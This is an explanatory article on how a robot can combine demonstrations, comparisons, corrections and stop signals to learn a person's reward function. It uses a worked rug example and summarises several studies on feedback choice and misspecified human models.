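After a week, the cup robot's owner may have recorded some trips, pushed the robot off the rug, switched it off and told it which of two routes she prefers. The robot can learn only part of what she wants from each signal. The recordings don't show whether the rug is forbidden, the push gives no information about the goal, and the stop doesn't show which part of the plan was wrong. The robot could learn more by combining the signals, but it needs a way to weigh a push against a recording.

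Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by treating every signal as a choice. For each candidate reward function, the robot uses the choice model to calculate how likely the owner was to give each signal. Each kind of signal has its own option set and its own value of b, since someone may be better at comparing routes than at steering. The robot multiplies the probabilities of all the signals together, then multiplies the result by how probable the reward function seemed beforehand. It then rescales the results across all the candidates to add up to one, which gives its new beliefs.

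### A stop on the way to the rug

One recorded trip across the clear floor (route A) raised the robot's belief that the rug is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose the robot now sets off along route B, which crosses the rug, and the owner switches it off before it gets there. Stopping scores −1 because the cup doesn't arrive. With b at 1, the choice model gives these probabilities:

| | Reward of stopping | Reward of continuing | Probability that she stops it |
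|---|---|---|---|
| Rug harmless | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Rug forbidden | −1 | −5 | 0.98 |

The belief that the rug is forbidden rises to (0.65 × 0.98) / (0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.27), or about 0.87. The order of the signals makes no difference. The recording is 1.87 times as likely if the rug is forbidden, the stop is 3.65 times as likely, and the two together are about 6.8 times as likely.

But perhaps she stopped the robot because the cat had run in front of it. If the robot saw the cat, it could subtract another 5 from the reward of continuing in both rows. She would then almost certainly stop it whatever she thought about the rug, so the robot's belief would stay at about 0.66. A robot that didn't see the cat would raise its belief to 0.87 without any real evidence.

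The robot can allow for reasons it doesn't know about. Suppose that something unrelated makes her stop it on 20% of trips, and that otherwise she follows the model. The probabilities of a stop become 0.42 and 0.99, and the belief rises only to 0.82. This estimate is better when the robot can't see the cat, but someone has to supply the 20%.

### Choosing the next question

The robot could have avoided the stop by asking a question before it set off. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it should request whichever kind of feedback has the highest expected information. For every possible answer, the robot calculates how likely that answer is and how much uncertainty it would remove, then takes the average. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At a belief of 0.65, the robot has 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the rug. It could make any of these requests:

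| Request | Likely answer | Its probability if the rug is harmless | Its probability if the rug is forbidden | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear floor or detour?" | Clear floor | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |
| "Show me the way again." | Clear floor | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.27 bits |
| "Clear floor or rug?" | Clear floor | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.29 bits |
| "Rug or detour?" | Detour | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.56 bits |

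The last question is the most useful because it has a clear answer whether or not the rug is harmless. If the rug is harmless, the owner has no reason to prefer the clear floor to it, so she would answer the third question at random.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) generalize this point in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, where the expected information from a question equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. A car learning how fast to merge could halve its range of possible speeds by asking whether you prefer 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, but your answer would provide little information because people can't tell those speeds apart.

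An earlier method, volume removal, scores a question only by whether the robot can predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, showing the person the same clip twice is one of the best questions. They compared volume removal with choosing questions for expected information, testing 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. For each task, every participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the questions chosen for expected information easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

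Questions take up the person's time, so the robot can subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and stop when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 bits per question. The robot should ask "Rug or detour?" because it expects to gain more than that from the answer. If the owner picks the detour, the belief rises to 0.94, and asking again would bring only 0.18 bits, so the robot should stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when the robot chooses questions by expected information.

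### Demonstrations before comparisons

In the rug example, a comparison is more useful than a demonstration, but the robot there has only one yes-or-no fact left to learn. A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit, while a demonstration picks out one trajectory from a huge number and so can reveal much more when several weights are unknown.

Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated 25-by-25 grids with three unknown reward weights, averaging over 50 true reward functions. The robot learned a lot from the first demonstrations and very little from later ones. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually narrowed the weights down further. A program that could choose between them did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. The simulated person never made a mistake, though, which probably made demonstrations look more useful than they would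 be with real people, who find them harder to give than comparisons.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a robot system that always uses demonstrations first, to get a rough estimate of the reward function's weights, and then refines that estimate with comparisons. In simulation, the system learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm. The paper's description of the set-up mentions only 25 comparisons per run, so it isn't clear where the figures of 30 and 35 come from.

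Bıyık and colleagues explain the order in a longer paper that extends this work. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen it can ask better questions. In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, starting with the demonstration was consistently better than adding it after the comparisons, though the differences were small. Whether the owner gives a demonstration matters much more than when she gives it.

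Palan and colleagues also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they had worked about equally well with a simulated teacher. People judged that the robot did the task better when taught with the combination, and they would rather use that method again (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find the combination significantly easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

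The robots that learned from demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. In one test scene, the block stood closer to the arm than it had during training, and the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the block that this outweighed reaching the goal. A few comparisons seem to have prevented this. But nobody taught with comparisons alone, so we can't tell whether the single demonstration helped. The comparisons also came one at a time, each chosen based on earlier answers, so the benefit could come from the timing as well as from the kind of feedback.

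A further experiment used comparisons to correct the demonstration. Each question included the person's demonstration as an option until she preferred one of the robot's trajectories, which then replaced it. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, the robot learned as much from 10 such questions as from well over 25 ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller with a good demonstration. People can therefore use comparisons to reject their own attempts, which is useful when they know what they want but can't steer the robot well enough to show it.

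### More than two kinds

Mehta and Losey use physical corrections as well as demonstrations and comparisons. In their example, a worker teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg by guiding it through the whole task, correcting the angle of the leg on the next attempt, and later ranking several of the arm's own attempts. The worker can give these signals in any order, and the robot can also prompt the worker to rank trajectories chosen to reduce its uncertainty.

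In tests with real robot arms, a neural network trained on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons learned tasks more accurately than methods that combined demonstrations with only corrections or only comparisons. The extra kind of feedback may not explain the whole gain, because the network could also learn rewards that the other methods had no features for.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is a broader test with six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description here assigns a value to a group of similar situations and actions, much as the owner might say "being on the rug is bad". A program generated all the feedback, about 10,000 pieces of each kind for each of ten simulated tasks, which included walking robots and motorway driving.

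Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no general advantage but worked relatively well when there was little feedback. The ranking may not apply to feedback from people, because the program calculated each description by averaging the true reward over its group of situations, and no owner could do that for 10,000 groups.

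The study then combined all six kinds by training a separate reward model on each and averaging their predictions. On one running task, the combination matched the best single kind. On a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In an earlier trial on the running task, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone. Combinations that included corrections, the weakest kind in that trial, did worse, so adding another kind of feedback can make an agent worse.

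These results don't count directly against Jeon and colleagues' rule, which multiplies rather than averages. Averaging gives an uninformative reward model the same weight as an informative one. With multiplication, a signal that is equally likely under every reward function doesn't affect the result.

### What the choice of signal reveals

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the robot decides what to ask for, because the person then has only one kind of feedback in mind. The assumption fails when the person can choose between several kinds.

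Suppose the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the clear floor, which scores 0 whether or not the rug is forbidden. The simplest way to include this is to put continuing, stopping and pushing in a single option set. An owner who objects to the rug would now push the robot 73% of the time and stop it only 27% of the time, because a push protects the rug and still delivers the cup. An owner who doesn't object would stop it 16% of the time. The stop therefore raises the robot's belief that the rug is forbidden from 0.65 to only 0.76, instead of 0.87.

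Jeon and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which the person first picks a kind of feedback and then a signal of that kind. They tested it in a simulated grid with a goal and a patch of lava. When every correction led through the lava, switching the robot off was strong evidence that lava is bad. When a safe correction existed, using it instead of the off switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. A robot that took the choice of signal into account learned more than one that didn't, and its advantage grew as the simulated person chose more sensibly.

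When the simulated person picked between the two kinds of feedback at random, a robot that still read meaning into the choice formed badly distorted beliefs and performed worse. If the person was even moderately sensible, an inexact estimate of how sensible made little difference. An owner, however, may stop the robot simply because the switch is in her hand and the robot is across the room. Jeon and colleagues note that a model could include the effort each signal takes, but their experiments didn't.

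### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot that multiplies probabilities usually becomes more confident as signals accumulate, even if its model of the owner is wrong. Suppose the rug is harmless, but the cat causes three stops that the robot attributes to the rug. The robot's belief that the rug is forbidden then rises from 0.65 to 0.99. Using different kinds of signal doesn't automatically prevent this, because they can share a cause. For example, an owner who always walks the same route out of habit may push the robot back onto it for the same reason.

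Signals can also conflict because they reflect different things. Palan and colleagues cite a study which found that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do, so their demonstrations favour a more aggressive style than their comparisons do. Multiplication produces a compromise that depends on how many signals of each kind the car has, although only the comparisons show how the person wants to be driven.

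Palan and colleagues found some direct evidence that more data can hurt. In the simulated reaching task, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one, though three were still better than none. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce on this task, so extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

Their formula may have contributed. It scores a demonstration by its reward alone, without the sum over the alternatives that makes a demonstration implicit evidence against them. In the rug example, the clear floor scores 0 under both reward functions, so without that sum a demonstration of it would leave the robot's belief at 0.5.

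The robot's conclusion also depends on b, the reliability that the engineer assumes for each kind of feedback. In the rug example, a stop raises the belief to 0.87 if b for stops is 1, to 0.77 if it is 0.3, and to 0.98 if it is 3. Bıyık and colleagues set b for demonstrations by hand, at 0.02 in most experiments and at 0.2 when the demonstration came from a program that made no steering errors.

For comparisons, they describe a way to estimate reliability from the person's answers. The robot treats b as unknown and updates its beliefs about b and the reward together. If the person can answer "about equal", the robot can do the same with the smallest difference she notices. In their simulations, offering that answer also reduced the number of wrong choices.

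With only one kind of signal, b is hard to separate from the size of the rewards, because doubling b and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. With several kinds of signal about the same reward, the robot can estimate how reliable each kind is relative to the others. If the owner's comparisons agree closely with one another and with a plausible reward function, but her stops fit that function poorly, the robot can lower b for stops.

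*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* took a rougher approach and gave a kind of feedback more weight where several versions of its reward model agreed. Agreement measures only how consistent the predictions are, so it can't show whether the person was right. If the owner reliably stops the robot whenever the cat appears, and the cat likes to sit on the rug, the models could all treat the rug as the problem. Lowering b wouldn't fix this either, because her stops are reliable responses to the cat, which the robot's model leaves out. The robot would do better to ask her "Rug or detour?" when the cat is in another room.
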